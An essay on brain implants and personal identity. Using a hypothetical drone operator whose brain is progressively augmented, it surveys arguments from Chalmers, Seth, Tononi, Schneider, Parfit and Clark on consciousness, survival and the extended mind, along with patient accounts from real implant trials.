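Suppose surgeons turn the person who sees red into the copy who sees blue, replacing a tenth of the brain at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the colour noticeably. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon circuit from that step beside the neurons it matches, with a switch that decides which one connects to the rest of the brain. If someone flips the switch back and forth while the person looks at an apple, the apple should change colour for her each time. But she will notice nothing,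 because the rest of her brain receives the same signals from either circuit.

This argument assumes that people notice a large change in their experience if they are paying attention. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that they may not, citing experiments in which people miss large changes in what they see. The comparison is imperfect, since people in such experiments can usually see the change once someone points it out, whereas the person with the switch could never detect it, even while watching the apple and knowing exactly what to look for. According to Mogensen, though, Chalmers himself now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

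Chalmers concedes that carrying out the switch experiment would be pointless, because everyone knows the person would report no change. The chips guarantee that report whether or not her experience changes. The two arguments therefore show how odd it would be for people's experience to differ from what they believe about it. That oddness is a fairly good reason to think an exact copy would be conscious, but not a good enough reason for a healthy person to have the operation.

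The operator also wouldn't get an exact copy of her brain. An employer who pays for stage 4 wants a brain that works faster or better, which means one with a different functional organization. Even if Chalmers is right, his principle guarantees her experience only if the operation gives her no new abilities.

### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

An exact copy might not be possible anyway. Seth describes several ways a neuron's function depends on its chemistry. One example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that neurons signal with nitric oxide. The gas passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along a connection from one neuron to the next, so chips would have to detect it at an impractical number of places.

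Another example is that some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent damaging molecules from building up inside them. A chip has no such molecules, so to fire at the same moments it would have to keep calculating what state a living cell would be in.

Chalmers's reply to this kind of objection is that his principle covers only systems with the same organization, so if silicon can't reproduce a neuron's organization, the principle doesn't apply, which is different from being false. He is right, but then anyone offered an inexact chip can't rely on the principle for reassurance. Seth argues that if the chips make a person's brain work differently, there is no reason to assume that their consciousness will be unaffected.

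Engineers might do better by replacing a whole block of tissue at once. They could simulate the nitric oxide inside the block and deal with the real gas only at the edges, where the block meets living cells. The copy would be approximate, but that might be enough. People stay conscious through fevers and strong coffee, both of which alter the brain's chemistry, so consciousness evidently doesn't depend on every chemical detail, though nobody knows which details matter.

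### Does consciousness need living matter?

Searle argues that consciousness is a biological product of the brain. A substitute would need the same power to produce it, and giving the right answers wouldn't show that the substitute had that power. Seth similarly points out that a computer can simulate a rainstorm in great detail without anything inside it getting wet.

A simulated rainstorm, which gets nothing wet, is a better comparison for a brain simulated on a distant computer than for a chip inside someone's head. The chip sends real signals to neurons and muscles, much as an artificial heart pumps real blood. If consciousness is like pumping, any part that does the same job will preserve it, but if it is more like wetness, the material matters. The thought experiments don't reveal which comparison is right.

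Seth goes further than Searle and argues that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps the brain regulate the body and keep it alive. Seth thinks people experience this regulation as emotion and mood, and that their other experiences may rest on a basic feeling of being alive.

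Even single cells must work to stay alive, constantly rebuilding their own parts and maintaining their own boundaries, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory doesn't make itself, and neither does a chip. Seth concludes that what a brain does probably can't be separated from what it is made of, though he accepts that life need not be based on carbon and that his arguments don't disprove the opposing view.

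This account explains well why so much of experience concerns the body, but it is a weaker reason to think that chips would end experience. Even if consciousness evolved because it helped animals stay alive, it may not need a living brain. Neurons keep maintaining themselves under a general anaesthetic, so self-maintenance isn't sufficient for consciousness, and no experiment has shown that it is necessary. The account also doesn't give the operator a safe limit on replacement, because if surgeons replaced a tenth of her brain, the rest of it and her body would still be alive.

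### How the chips are connected

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason for doubt. On this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. If signals pass through a system in only one direction, with no feedback, its Φ is zero and it is not conscious, however intelligently it behaves. Two systems can therefore behave identically although only one is conscious.

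Whether the operator stayed conscious would depend on how the replacement was wired. If each neuron had its own chip, and the chips affected one another as the neurons had, her consciousness might survive. If a single conventional processor computed what all the neurons would have done, the original physical structure would be lost, and her consciousness would probably be lost too.

Chalmers would expect her to stay conscious in both cases. In one version of his thought experiment, tiny people replace the neurons, then take over one another's tasks until one of them does everything, keeping written records. Chalmers argues that the whole system, not the tiny person, would still have the original experiences. So if a manufacturer merged a thousand chips into one processor to save power, the change would be harmless on his view but possibly disastrous on Tononi's, and the operator's doctors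 couldn't find out which it was by talking to her.

Integrated information theory is disputed. Critics object, for example, that it would imply that some very simple grids of components are conscious. But it shows that "silicon" is too broad a category, because two silicon implants that produce the same behaviour could differ in the respect that matters for consciousness.

### Schneider's chip test

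The philosopher Susan Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, proposes to find out by experiment. Doctors would temporarily suppress a small part of someone's brain that contributes to conscious experience, and let a chip do its work. The person would then consider whether anything was missing from her experience. If she noticed no loss, that would be some reason to think that this type of chip can support consciousness. Doctors could repeat the test on one part after another until they had replaced the whole brain.

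If she did notice a loss, they would stop. One failure wouldn't rule out silicon, because the chip might be badly made or badly connected, but repeated failures with well-made chips would count against it.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) make the strongest criticism in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Suppose a chip takes over a region involved in feeling thirsty. When the person considers whether she is still thirsty, the part of her brain that does the checking has to get its information from the chip. A good chip sends the same signals as the tissue it replaced, so she will sincerely say that she is thirsty whether or not she feels anything. If the chip replaces the part that does the checking, her report is even weaker evidence of what she feels.

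Udell and Schwitzgebel say Schneider's test has an "audience problem". She wants the test because she doesn't trust an all-silicon person who claims to be conscious. But anyone with that doubt should also doubt the reports people make while their parts are being replaced, especially near the end, and anyone who trusts those reports has little need for the test.

Schneider could reply that her method replaces only a little of the brain at a time, and she thinks losing one small part is unlikely to end someone's consciousness or intelligence. The first reports would therefore come from people whose brains were still almost entirely biological. But Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that the loss might happen late in the process, or be of a kind that people can't detect in themselves. A chip that sends the right signals can also mislead a mostly biological brain.

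The objection holds for chips that copy brain tissue well. But Schneider expects silicon to differ from neurons at the smallest scale, and the test could reveal some of those differences. If the operator said that colours had gone dull, there would be an excellent reason to take the chip out. The test is therefore better at detecting bad chips than at proving good ones safe. Udell and Schwitzgebel also suggest that supporters of integrated information theory could use the test to check whether the chips preserve the right internal organization.

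The risk is much easier to accept for someone who has already lost the experience that a chip might fail to support, such as a person whose stroke destroyed the part of her brain that produces vision. A chip that lets her walk across a room safely benefits her whether or not she sees anything. The drone operator, however, would give up tissue that certainly contributes to her experience in exchange for a part that might not.

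### Implants that leave the brain in place

At stages 2 and 3 the operator keeps her biological brain, so these doubts about replacement give her little reason to fear that she would stop being conscious. Schneider's warning, in a Nautilus extract from her book, is about replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips. Integrated information theory does give the operator some reason for concern, because a tight enough connection between brain and machine could change which physical system counts as the conscious whole. Today's implants connect to far too few neurons for that to be likely.

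Surgery could still injure the patient, and stimulation could change how she feels. But an add-on doesn't have to be conscious to be useful, any more than glasses do. The brain already does a lot unconsciously, including much of the processing that turns light into a view of solid objects.

This matters more for more ambitious proposals such as McConaghy's bci/acc, in which silicon would eventually do most of a person's thinking. If Searle or Seth is right, nearly all of that thinking might happen without any experience. The person's biological brain would still be conscious and would receive the results, so the person would become far more capable without becoming more conscious.

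Even a modest add-on could reduce what the operator experiences. If software finds every vehicle for her, she no longer experiences searching. The brain tissue that did the searching is still there, so she can switch the device off, search for herself and decide which she prefers. After stage 4, she would have to make that comparison using the replacement parts.

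## Would the augmented person still be the same person?

Even if consciousness continued through every replacement, the person who went home afterwards might not be the drone operator. The operator might have died on the operating table and been succeeded by someone who had her memories and her job and believed herself to be the operator.

"The same person" can mean two things. When people say that a man was never the same person after the war, they mean that his character changed, not that he died and someone else came home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates this kind of change from persistence, which is whether someone still exists at all. An implant that made the operator bolder or colder would change what sort of person she was. Whether she would survive the change is a separate question, and philosophers have several rival answers to it.

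### Four tests of survival

According to the psychological theory, a person survives if her mental life continues. The simplest version, often attributed to the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, relies on memory: a past person is you if you can remember an experience she had. But suppose a lawyer remembers paying a library fine as a student. In old age she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten the fine and everything else from her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student isn't the old woman. That is impossible, because if the student and the old woman are each the same person as the lawyer, they must be the same person as each other.

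Modern versions of the theory, which Derek Parfit and many other philosophers have defended, use a looser link. Someone is "connected" to an earlier person if her mental states exist largely because of that person's mental states, as when she remembers an experience or keeps a belief. She is "continuous" with the earlier person if a chain of these connections joins them, even if the two have little in common. On this view, the old woman is the same person as the student.

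Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues instead that people are living animals. An animal survives as long as its biological life goes on, whatever happens to its mind, so the operator was once a foetus and could survive in a permanent vegetative state. If surgeons moved her brain into another woman's head, most people feel that she would wake up in the new body. An animalist has to say that she would stay behind in the old one, without a brain. Animalists accept this because they think the alternative is worse. A healthy human animal seems able to think, so if the operator isn't the animal in her chair, two thinkers are sitting there.

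On a third theory, a person's thinking depends on her brain and can't move to another material. Turner and Schneider (2020) call this brain-based materialism in *Could You Merge With AI?*. The operator would go wherever her brain went, and would die if surgeons replaced it. But the theory can't require her to keep the same atoms, because even neurons that last for decades keep replacing their molecules. It therefore has to explain why new molecules are harmless and a chip isn't. The best answer is probably that a neuron rebuilds itself and remains a living cell throughout.

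Marya Schechtman's narrative theory requires psychological connections, but a person must also be able to link the main events of her life into a story that she understands as her own. Turner and Schneider point out that this makes identity partly something a person does, whereas on the psychological theory it simply happens to her. The narrative theory seems better at explaining what sort of person someone is than whether she exists, since a woman who can no longer make sense of her life still exists and suffers a terrible loss.

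Other philosophers tie survival to a soul, or deny that there is any self to survive. Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, also mentions accounts that require only bare sentience. On those accounts, the operator's survival through stage 4 would depend on whether the artificial parts could support experience.

### The operator's chances

The four main theories give these verdicts on the operator:

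| Theory | Stage 2: implant reads her commands | Stage 3: implant adjusts her attention | Stage 4: artificial parts replace brain tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Survives | Survives | Survives if her memories, beliefs and character carry over |
| Living animal | Survives | Survives | Survives while her body stays alive |
| Brain | Survives | Survives | Survives a small replacement but not a complete one |
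| Narrative | Survives | Survives if she can still account for her life | Survives if her mind carries over and she can still account for her life |

Stage 2 gives her a new way to steer, which no theory counts as death. Stage 3 causes difficulty only for the narrative theory. If the implant draws her attention to certain vehicles without her knowledge, she may credit her own instincts for noticing them, making her story about herself partly false. She would still survive under that theory, since most people's stories about themselves are partly false.

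A device could also write the story for her. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which are wearable cameras whose pictures software can arrange into a biography of the wearer. They leave open whether this would weaken her identity or support it, as a diary supports memory. It would probably depend on whether she still corrected the software's mistakes about her.

The theories disagree most at stage 4. Animalism places the least importance on keeping the original brain, even though it sounds like the most biological theory. It implies that an artificial part in the head is no worse than an artificial kidney, provided the animal goes on living, so the operator would survive even if she woke up remembering nothing. On the psychological theory, she would cease to exist if she lost her whole mental life, but she would survive a replacement that preserved it. On the brain theory, a complete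 replacement would kill her however good it was.

According to both the animal and brain theories, a person can't survive uploading, because no living tissue goes to the computer. Defenders of psychological theories disagree about whether copying a brain's contents creates the right kind of link for the person to survive.

Nobody could settle the matter by examining the person who woke up. Whichever theory was true, that person would have the operator's memories and would insist on being the operator.

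### Schneider's argument

Schneider uses this uncertainty against people who want to merge with AI. Many transhumanists believe that a person is a pattern, the way a brain processes information, including its senses, memory, attention and reasoning. In a passage that Nautilus reprints from her book, Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the pattern can last for years. If a person is only a pattern, that person could in principle move from neurons to silicon.

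Schneider's argument starts from the transhumanists' own theory, and can be set out like this:

1. A person is essentially a pattern.
2. Nobody can survive the loss of what is essential to her.
3. Radical enhancement changes the pattern a great deal.
4. So the enhanced being may be a successor, and the original person may be gone.

Turner and Schneider conclude that knowingly giving up an essential property, even to become superintelligent, would be "tantamount to suicide". A transhumanist who rejects the first premise has to give another account of what a person is. If a person is her brain, replacing the brain would still kill her.

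The pattern theory has another problem, which Schneider illustrates with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who could die at any moment from a brain condition, pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android. When the scan ends, he is still in his old body. The android has the same pattern and believes that it is Jake, but there are now two of them, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider suggests also requiring that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time, which only the man in the scanner does. But this requirement rules out uploading, which many transhumanists want the theory to allow.

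Turner and Schneider also object that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists at a particular time and makes things happen. A transhumanist could reply that a person is one running of a program, as a concert is one performance of a piece. That would explain why Jake isn't the android, since two orchestras playing the same symphony give two performances. But then an upload also looks like a new performance, which would make it a different person from the original.

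The problem of copies doesn't affect the operator at stage 4, because surgeons would replace her parts in place, without creating a second set. Her survival depends on how much the pattern can change and whether the material matters. Schneider doesn't claim to know either. She told TNW that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact" (*Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself*, 2019). The argument is therefore best read as a warning that radical merging might kill people without anyone noticing, not as proof that it would.

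### Egan's jewel

Schneider's most vivid example is Egan's (1995) science fiction story *Learning to Be Me*, in which almost everyone has a small computer, the "jewel", inside their skull. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher slightly rebuilds it whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when the brain has already begun to decline. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body, turn off the teacher and check for a week that the jewel still matches the brain. They then scrape out the brain and replace it with a spongy substitute that can't think.

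In an op-ed for the *Financial Times*, Schneider asks readers to assume that the jewel works perfectly and to say whether they are the brain or the jewel. She thinks they can't be the jewel, because the brain and its consciousness exist alongside it. She also finds it implausible that consciousness would jump into the jewel when the brain was destroyed. She argues that anyone who had the operation would more likely have "inadvertently killed" themselves.

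The story's ending seems to support her, because by the time of the switch there are clearly two minds, and the operation kills one of them. The narrator's body stops obeying him and calmly carries on without him. He realises that the teacher has broken down and that he is the jewel, which never controlled the body. He hides the fault and goes through with the switch. The brain then spends its last week trapped and terrified before the surgeons destroy it.

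But the story has two minds because the jewel has stopped matching the brain, whereas Schneider's version assumes that the jewel works perfectly. As a teenager, the narrator decides that as long as the brain and jewel match, there is only one person with a spare organ, much as people have two kidneys. A transhumanist can say the same. Schneider's answer is still more natural, since two things that think the same thoughts are still two things, but it won't convince someone who already believes that the pattern is the person.

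The jewel is also a complete copy that takes over all at once, so the story is a better objection to uploading than to the gradual replacement at stage 4, which never involves a second complete mind.

### People change anyway

Ordinary growth also changes a person's pattern. At 40, the operator has few of the beliefs and wishes she had at six, and has forgotten most of what happened to her then, but nobody thinks growing up killed the six-year-old. So a large change in the pattern isn't enough to show that someone has died.

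The psychological theory explains why people remain the same person as they grow up. Each year's beliefs and memories come largely from those of the year before. Gradual enhancement might preserve this continuity in the same way. This is a good reply to Schneider's fourth step, at least for slow changes, but it doesn't apply to someone who receives five years' worth of upgrades in an afternoon.

The source of the changes also matters. A child's new beliefs mostly come through her own experience and judgement, even when her parents push her. Suppose a manufacturer replaced one of the operator's convictions every month. Each month she would keep nearly all her earlier memories and beliefs, so the chain would hold and she could continue to exist. But after 20 years the company's convictions might have replaced all of her original ones, and she could have lost much of what she cares about.

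Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, argues that the puzzle comes partly from treating identity and change as incompatible. He sees living things as processes that last by constantly changing, so change alone would not make the operator a different person. But this offers little to transhumanists, because the processes he describes are biological. He doubts that a system dependent on assembly lines and power grids could organise and regulate itself as an organism does. People with pacemakers also depend on factories, so this can't be an objection to every device, but it is a stronger objection to a mind with no living parts.

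#### Adding without replacing

Turner and Schneider recommend that enhancements support intact brain tissue rather than replace it. They suggest using biological therapies to keep the brain healthy for longer. On the psychological theory, a memory aid could even strengthen someone's identity, for example by giving a woman with Alzheimer's disease access to memories she would otherwise lose.

This is sensible advice for someone who doesn't know which theory is true, because a modest add-on passes all four tests. Turner and Schneider admit that a radical enough add-on might not. In McConaghy's bci/acc proposal, for example, the brain could remain intact while silicon came to do nearly all the thinking. According to the brain and animal theories, the person would still be alive, but her old memories and aims might have very little influence on what the whole system did.

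They also want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, perhaps with counselling like that offered before genetic tests. Customers should certainly know. But being told that "philosophers disagree about whether you will still exist" gives them no probability to weigh against the benefits, unlike being told that an operation carries a 2 per cent risk of bleeding.

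### Parfit: is there always an answer?

In Egan's story, the narrator's wife is afraid to switch. He asks whether she would still be herself if doctors replaced a small part of her brain after a stroke, and she says yes. He then asks about ten such operations, or a thousand, and demands to know the "magic percentage" at which she would stop being herself. She replies that surviving one operation doesn't show that she would survive them all. She is right, since a man can lose any single hair without going bald but can't lose all of them.

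Still, it is hard to say where the limit would be. Schneider credits Parfit with this observation, and told TNW that a line at 15 per cent or 75 per cent would seem arbitrary. Suppose surgeons could replace 1 per cent of the drone operator's brain, or 2 per cent, and so on up to 100. She would surely survive the smallest operation but, if the brain theory is true, not the largest. Yet it seems absurd that she would live if they replaced 43 per cent and die if they replaced 44.

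Many people nevertheless feel that every case in the row must have a definite answer. Coseru traces this feeling to the idea that a person is something over and above her body and mental states, such as a soul, which would be either present or absent. Parfit thought that no such extra thing exists. If he was right, someone who knew exactly which tissue the surgeons had replaced, and which memories and traits remained, would know everything there was to know. In the middle of the row, the question "is it still her?" might have no true answer, just as there is no exact year in which Latin became Italian.

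This is hard for a patient on the operating table to accept. If the surgeon expects the person who wakes up to be in pain, the patient wants to know whether she will feel it, and "there's no answer" sounds like an evasion. On Parfit's view, someone will feel the pain and remember having dreaded it, but there need not be a further fact about whether that person is the patient.

#### Why identity might not matter

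Parfit also argued, using a case of division, that people have no reason to care about identity for its own sake. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose they transplanted each half of the operator's cerebrum into a different empty head. Both people who woke up would be psychologically continuous with her. She can't be both of them, because they are two people and she is one. A common answer is that she is neither, so the operation ends her existence.

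But the same theory says that she would have survived if surgeons had destroyed one half of her brain and transplanted the other. It would be very odd for her to beg them to destroy half her brain to save her life. Parfit concluded that she would lose nothing important by dividing. On his view, she has reason to want a future person who is psychologically connected or continuous with her, whether or not that person is her.

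Not everyone accepts this. David Lewis, for example, held that two people had shared the body all along and the surgeons merely separated them, so nobody died. His view preserves the importance of identity, but it means the number of people in a room today can depend on whether someone has an operation next year.

#### Does this comfort someone who merges to survive AI?

Parfit's view offers some comfort. If the person who leaves hospital after stage 4 loves the same people, remembers the same childhood and carries on with the same plans, the operator has most of what Parfit thought worth wanting, and she needn't worry about whether it counts as survival. Calling the procedure "suicide" would also be misleading, because ordinary suicide leaves nobody to carry on that mental life.

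But the comfort depends on how much of her carries over, and trying to keep pace with AI is likely to reduce that. To think thousands of times faster, she would need to replace most of her brain with something that worked differently. The result might remember her life as a tiny part of what it knew and share few of her aims. A chain of gradual changes could still link her to it, but few direct connections would remain, and a merge that defended her more effectively against AI might preserve even less of her.

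Parfit's view also weakens one reason for merging. If what matters can continue in someone else, the operator could preserve some of it by raising children, teaching students or helping to build a separate AI that shared her values. These links are much weaker than a lifetime of memories, and they would not comfort someone who wants to be alive next year. A closely connected successor may be much better than nothing for a person who is dying anyway. But a healthy person would be giving up certain survival for a disputed kind, so she would need to be very sure that the danger from AI was real and that merging would protect her from it.

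### What patients say about themselves

Evidence from real implants shows how a device can change a person's sense of who she is. It can't settle which theory of survival is true, because no patient has had anything like stage 4.

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people in an Australian trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned which patterns came before each patient's seizures. A handheld device then warned the patient, who could take medication or go somewhere safe. The implant only read from the brain, so any effect on the patients' sense of themselves came from the operation, the information and what they did with it.

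Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control, and one ignored the warnings. Patient 6 said that the device was "like an alien at first" but eventually "became me", and that with it "I found myself". She could bake and shower without fear, and felt able to do anything. Patient 3, by contrast, became very depressed. Her device was always beeping and showing red, which kept reminding her of the epilepsy she had coped with by pretending it didn't exist.

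The narrative theory explains this contrast well, because similar information fitted the story one woman wanted to tell about herself and contradicted the other's. *Narrative Devices* applies a version of the theory to the trial and argues that the original analysis took too narrow a view of how such information can affect identity by counting only two of the six as having a changed sense of self.

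The woman who found herself was Rita Leggett, according to later reports. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* says she lived happily with the device for three years. In 2013 her neurologist told her that its maker, NeuroVista, had run out of money and that the device would have to come out. Gilbert has said that Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it, and that she was the last person in the trial to give it up. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* describes the removal as forced. Her doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could, but without the company nobody would have supported it if a lead broke or the battery failed. Whether patients should have a right to keep such devices is a legal question.

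On all four theories, Leggett survived the removal, and she mourned what she had lost. But losing the implant seems to have been worse than losing a useful tool. *Consent in flux* likens removing a device to replacing a faulty keyboard when the user regards the device as a tool, but argues that the comparison fails once the device has become part of how the user acts and thinks of herself.

At least some of her grief has a simpler explanation. The implant had protected her from the constant fear of an unexpected seizure, and its removal brought the fear back. A drug that stopped her seizures might also have made her feel that she had found herself, but we wouldn't say she had merged with the drug. Her own account includes both merging and relief from fear, since she speaks of the device becoming her and of being able to have a bath safely.

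*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) draws on interviews with one participant over six years, which give far more detail than a questionnaire could. Her case shows that a person can come to regard an implant as part of herself and suffer when she loses it, but not how common that is, or whether the change came from the implant itself or from having fewer fears. Another user might want the device removed, as Patient 3's case shows.

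#### Personality and deep-brain stimulation

Deep-brain stimulation is closer to stage 3 because it changes brain activity directly. Kamienski's estranged patients had this treatment, but researchers dispute how much it changes personality.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a change of personality. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of about 100 publications on removing implants, found only seven that discussed identity as integral to the subject. One of them reported that patients could lose interest in things that had preoccupied them, but this was hard to distinguish from psychiatric disorders such as mania. The difference matters because doctors can try to treat mania, perhaps by adjusting the implant's current, while a patient may not want treatment for a lasting change in what she cares about.

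The cause is also hard to identify. Parkinson's disease can itself affect mood and motivation, and doctors often change a patient's drugs after the operation. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people with deep-brain stimulation, in which those who felt most alienated by their illness before surgery also felt most estranged from themselves afterwards. This suggests that estrangement depends on the patient's history as well as the electrodes. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that nobody should claim to predict a personality change from the implant alone.

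These are good reasons not to say that deep-brain stimulation generally turns people into someone else, but they don't justify dismissing the patients who feel that it has. Some changes may go unreported, because people don't always notice when they have changed. The existing interviews are enough to justify warning patients before surgery, but not to estimate how likely a change is.

A better study would measure patients' personalities before the operation and several times afterwards, with the stimulation on and off where that was safe. It would include reports from relatives as well as patients, and compare the patients with similar people who took medication instead. If the drone operator's employer ever proposed stage 3, it should start collecting the same measurements well before surgery. She has no illness for the implant to relieve, so any change would be easier to trace to the device.

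## Where does the human end and the machine begin?

Rita Leggett said that her seizure implant "became me". If that was literally true, the surgeons who took it out removed part of a person rather than a piece of equipment that she badly needed. To decide whether it was, we need some rule about where a person stops and a machine starts.

People also use the same words to ask whether a whole being is a human or a machine. The answer can differ from the one about its parts. A steel hip may not be part of its owner's living body, but nobody thinks it makes the owner less human.

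### Six places to draw the line

The skin is the simplest boundary between human and machine, but it does not always separate them. A pacemaker sits under the skin of the chest, yet it is as much a machine as a phone on a table, with a battery and a circuit in a metal case. Where a device sits does affect how much harm someone can do by interfering with it, because a thief can just take the phone but would have to cut the patient open to take the pacemaker.

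If we classify parts by their material, the pacemaker counts as a machine again, because it contains no living cells. But if a laboratory grew human neurons on a chip and trained them to steer a small robot, the same test would count the neurons as human, even though they are only tissue and not a human being.

Perhaps origin matters more. Humans are born and grow, whereas people design and build machines. This rule correctly separates the drone operator from her drone. The neurons in the dish are harder to place because they grew, but only after a technician had put them on the chip for a purpose. The rule also gives odd results for whole people. The operator was born, so she would count as human even if surgeons replaced every cell in her body with silicon. A perfect living copy of her assembled in a laboratory would count as a machine.

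Under a rule about function, whether a thing is part of a person depends on what it does, regardless of its history. A pacemaker does part of the heart's job, so it is part of the patient in much the same way as her heart is. But plenty of things do human jobs without being part of anyone. Millions of people use their phones instead of their memories to keep telephone numbers, and they would not say the phone is part of them.

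Control is another possible test of whether a part is the operator's, but a part can be hers without it. The parts of her brain that normally keep her awake are certainly hers, even though they don't wait for her command. Her stage 2 implant would pass this test, since the drone turns when she intends a turn. Her stage 3 implant, which stimulates her brain when her attention drifts, would fail for the same reason those parts of her brain would, so failing doesn't show that the implant isn't hers.

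The last candidate is consciousness, which, as far as anyone can tell, the operator has and her phone lacks. But it doesn't mark the edge of a person, because a brain does much of its work unconsciously, such as finding a word or retrieving a memory. It also doesn't distinguish humans from everything else, since dogs are conscious and philosophers disagree about whether silicon could be.

So every rule gets some cases wrong. This is less worrying because the rules mostly serve different practical purposes. A surgeon planning a scan needs to know which parts are metal, while an accident investigator needs to know who was in control.

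### Otto's notebook

The rule about function has the most developed defence. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that things outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind if they play the right role in it.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call that thinking. If the implant's rotation counts as thinking, it is hard to say why the button's doesn't, unless being inside the skull matters for its own sake.

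Philosophers call the idea behind this the parity principle. Under this principle, a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. The principle should also apply in reverse. An implant that played the radio into someone's hearing nerves would be no more part of her mind than a radio on a shelf.

The best-known example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto did too, because the notebook guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If he had written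 "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even if everything inside his head had been the same.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what it says automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

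Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial. They are less sure that a person must have accepted the belief in the past, because people may pick up some beliefs without ever considering them. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but brief interruptions like this don't matter, because Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep either.

Leggett's implant meets the first three criteria fairly well. It was with her all the time, its warnings were easy to notice, and she trusted them enough to take a bath. Another patient in the trial ignored the warnings. On this theory, identical devices could be part of one patient's mind but not another's.

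Clark and Chalmers don't claim that consciousness spreads into the notebook. They do think that the self extends into it, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her body. Burning Otto's notebook would be more like damaging his brain than like burning a stranger's diary. (A footnote explains that the order of the two names reflects how firmly each believed the thesis, and Clark's comes first.)

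### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, they say, is that it was coupled to the mathematician.

Adams and Aizawa argue that being connected to something doesn't make a thing part of it, and they call the mistake of assuming it does the "coupling-constitution fallacy". The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Constant use and trust don't change this, since someone could carry a rock everywhere and trust it completely without the rock becoming part of her memory.

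Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on what happens inside it. Thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas words on paper mean something only because people have agreed on it. Brains also process information very differently from ordinary gadgets, which is why a DVD player can't recognise a face. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process mental. They also claim only that the mind is confined to the head given present-day brains and tools, a position they call "contingent intracranialism" in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*. That leaves room for an implant to become part of someone's mind one day, but only if it works in the right way and isn't merely plugged in.

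In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that much of the dispute comes from the two sides misunderstanding each other. He argues that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because its contents guide him as beliefs would, not just because it is connected to him. A rock has no contents that could guide anyone to a museum. Clark also doubts that everything in a thought must have meaning of its own. For example, people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, where by convention the overlap stands for what two groups share. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains how people came to have such images, not what gives the image in someone's head its meaning.

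In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads across a connected system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. A pencil has no stake in whether a sum is right. Otto arguably meets the condition, since he would cross out the address in his notebook if he found the museum somewhere else.

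The objection refutes the claim that a fast enough link will make a computer part of its user. Much of the enthusiasm for merging relies on that claim, because it focuses on the speed of the link. The objection is weaker against the argument from function, where the remaining disagreement is about how closely to compare the notebook with memory. Described broadly, both store an address and supply it when Otto or Inga needs it. In detail they are very different, because human memories fade and blend with one another, unlike written notes. A psychologist studying forgetting needs the detailed description, but someone deciding whether it would be wrong to take Otto's notebook away needs only the broad one.

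### Can an AI be part of someone's mind?

Otto wrote his notebook himself, and it contains only what he put there. Generative AI composes new text, and a company usually owns it.

According to New Scientist, Clark doesn't think that handing mental work to such systems is good or bad in itself, but he worries that people who rely on online services make themselves vulnerable if those services become unavailable. This worry follows from his theory, because if a service has become part of how someone thinks, an outage takes away part of their mind.

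Clark has also looked at the relationship from the machine's side. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using 58 of his publications. Software finds the stored passages closest in meaning to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended AI system, even though the arrangement looks rather like Otto and his notebook, with the AI as Otto.

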